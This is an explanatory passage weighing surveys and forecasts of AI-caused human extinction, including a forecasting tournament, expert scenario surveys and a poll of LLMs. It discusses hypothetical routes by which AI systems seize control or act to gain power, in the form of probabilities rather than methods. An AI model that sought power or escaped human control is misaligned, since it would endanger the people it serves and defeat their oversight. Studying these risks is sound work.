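The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked about extinction separately in a tournament it ran for 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The institute counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. That threshold is close to Vermeer's estimate of how many people could rebuild the population.

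The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, and the median specialist in existential risk gave 4.75%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much, even though the participants discussed their reasons for months and could earn money by persuading others.

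The gap may partly reflect who took part. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have taken extinction more seriously than their colleagues.

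By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
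| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters were further off. This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less about AI progress, but it is weaker evidence about which group is right about extinction. Someone who initially trusted both groups equally would put the risk of extinction halfway between their estimates, at about 1.7%. The experts gave about 2.5 times as much probability to what happened, so this person might now give them 72% of the weight, which would raise the combined estimate only to about 2.3%.

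Even that change may be too large. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the better forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. A forecaster who predicts test scores correctly can still be wrong about whether a powerful AI would kill people.

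Some good forecasters also disagree with the tournament's superforecasters. Members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier AI catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters gave only about a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which the tournament defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The estimates aren't directly comparable, because a takeover needn't kill anyone, but the different definitions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

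Humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about whether the superforecasters or the AI experts had made the better forecast. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the AI experts 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. Evidence about the steps before extinction, such as whether AI systems seize power or do enormous damage, would be much more useful.

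### Which route people expect

Few surveys on the likelihood of a disaster also cover how it would happen. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among several explanations.

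On average, respondents gave 26% to war and other misuse combined and 25% to "other" scenarios. The remaining 49% went to three scenarios in which AI systems take control: through one superintelligence, through many systems that seek influence, or gradually, as systems pursue measurable targets that people don't really want. War and misuse would exceed that share only if almost all of the "other" answers belonged with them, but several of those answers described variations on a takeover.

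Clarke and colleagues advise treating the results only as a rough guide, partly because the scenarios overlap. The respondents worked mainly at organisations that already took AI takeover seriously, which may have raised its share. They also answered more than two years before ChatGPT came out. The survey still counts against the claim that weaponisation is the most likely route, at least in the view of people who had studied the question.

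The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered disease. The AI estimate is more than four times the other two combined, but it might include some deaths caused by people using AI as a weapon, as well as deaths caused by AI acting against human wishes.

Weaponisation ranks higher as a concern when people consider harms short of extinction. About 73% of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. More of them were extremely concerned about this than about a catastrophe caused by an AI with badly set goals. These ratings don't separate how likely respondents thought a harm was from how bad they thought it would be.

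*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, answering only for risks they knew about. Between rounds, they saw other participants' answers and reasons and could revise their own.

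| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% |

Weapons and cyberattacks were also the most common top-three concern, chosen by 26.8% of experts. This supports the view that people using AI are the greater danger over the next few years. But the lead over misalignment is modest, and different experts rated the two risks. Some of the danger also falls under a separate category, dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%), which could cause harm through either misuse or misalignment.

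The threshold for a catastrophe was also far below extinction: more than a million deaths (about 0.012% of humanity), more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify if it cost enough. The experts could therefore be right that weaponisation is more likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, even if loss of control is more likely to cause extinction later. None of these polls supports calling weaponisation the most likely route to extinction.

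### Whether current methods can reach AGI

Many researchers have doubted that scaling up LLMs would be enough to produce AGI. In a survey of 475 people, included in a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI.

The survey was good evidence of what researchers thought at the time, but AI has changed a great deal since. The respondents had not seen GPT-6 Astra work out the rules of unfamiliar games or Claude settle the invariant subspace problem. However, much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and better software around the models, rather than scale alone. A sceptic could have been right about scaling and still underestimated how quickly developers would find other methods to add to it.

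Researchers' forecasts of particular abilities have also been very inaccurate. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Three years after the survey, Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This weakens any argument that AI can't soon do something because most researchers think it is far off, though it doesn't show that AGI is near, because mathematics is unusually easy to check.

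More recent forecasts also do not imply that humanity will end soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports on a newer expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's median member expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century", which would be a very large change, but of a size that people have lived through before.

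Forecasts of AGI are also only partly relevant to extinction, since an AI could be dangerous without being AGI, and an AGI might never try to harm anyone. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median respondent thought there was less than an even chance that any leading AI system in 2043 would act to gain power. Of the 11 traits covered, this was the only one given less than an even chance.

### Asking the models

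On 6 November 2026, Kauk put Grace and colleagues' general question to 241 LLMs from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability and then chose the most likely main cause from the four sources of risk that Hendrycks and colleagues described. Kauk repeated every query five times.

| | AI researchers, 2023 | LLMs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

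The models named rogue AI as the main cause in 88% of answers, and competitive pressures in 10%. Almost none chose malicious use.

Nearly all the models agree, but their answers may not be independent. LLMs learn from human writing about AI, which includes Grace and colleagues' results, many other estimates of around 10%, and many stories and essays about machines that rebel. Their developers then train them to give measured answers to contentious questions. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and other models may have relied on such sources without mentioning them.

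Opinions that share a source add little to one another. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, their average is about as informative as that of this many independent judges:

Independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the 241 models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their forecasts together are about as informative as 2 independent forecasts. If the correlation is 0.1, they are about as informative as 10. Nobody knows the true correlation, because nobody knows the right answer. But the models learned from much of the same text, so they probably share many of the same errors, and their close agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

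Malicious use could be nearly absent from the answers even if the models gave it considerable probability, because each model had to choose a single cause. A model that assigned 60% probability to rogue AI and 30% to malicious use would still have answered "rogue AI" every time. Clarke and colleagues' respondents could divide their probability among causes, which is partly why war and misuse received a substantial share. Kauk's category for competitive pressures also included automated warfare, so the 10% included some weaponisation.

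More expensive models gave higher estimates, with a typical model's estimate rising from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so their higher estimates might reflect a better understanding of what AI could do, or just more knowledge of the published arguments. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and checking whether their answers stay the same. Until someone does this, the poll is mainly evidence of what LLMs have learned from people.

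### What the numbers can bear

Individual estimates vary even more than the survey results. Axios reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while LeCun thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two recent estimates from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50%, though the cited statement gives no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These can't be averaged with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, because their periods and conditions differ.

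The surveys are strong evidence that concern about AI extends beyond a few eccentrics and people who stand to profit from it, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Experts on neural networks don't necessarily know how governments would respond to a takeover attempt or how many people would survive a pandemic, and nobody has a record of similar events to learn from.

Either the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% would justify a good deal of spending on safety. Applied to today's population of 8.2 billion, they amount to an average of about 31 million and 246 million deaths, respectively. The difference matters much more for a policy that would require very large sacrifices, such as halting AI development for decades, but the surveys are too unreliable to base that decision on.

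Hinton's much-quoted estimate of 10% to 20% partly reflects other people's opinions. In 2024 he said that his own impression was above 50%, but that he gave a lower figure because others disagreed. He later told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess".
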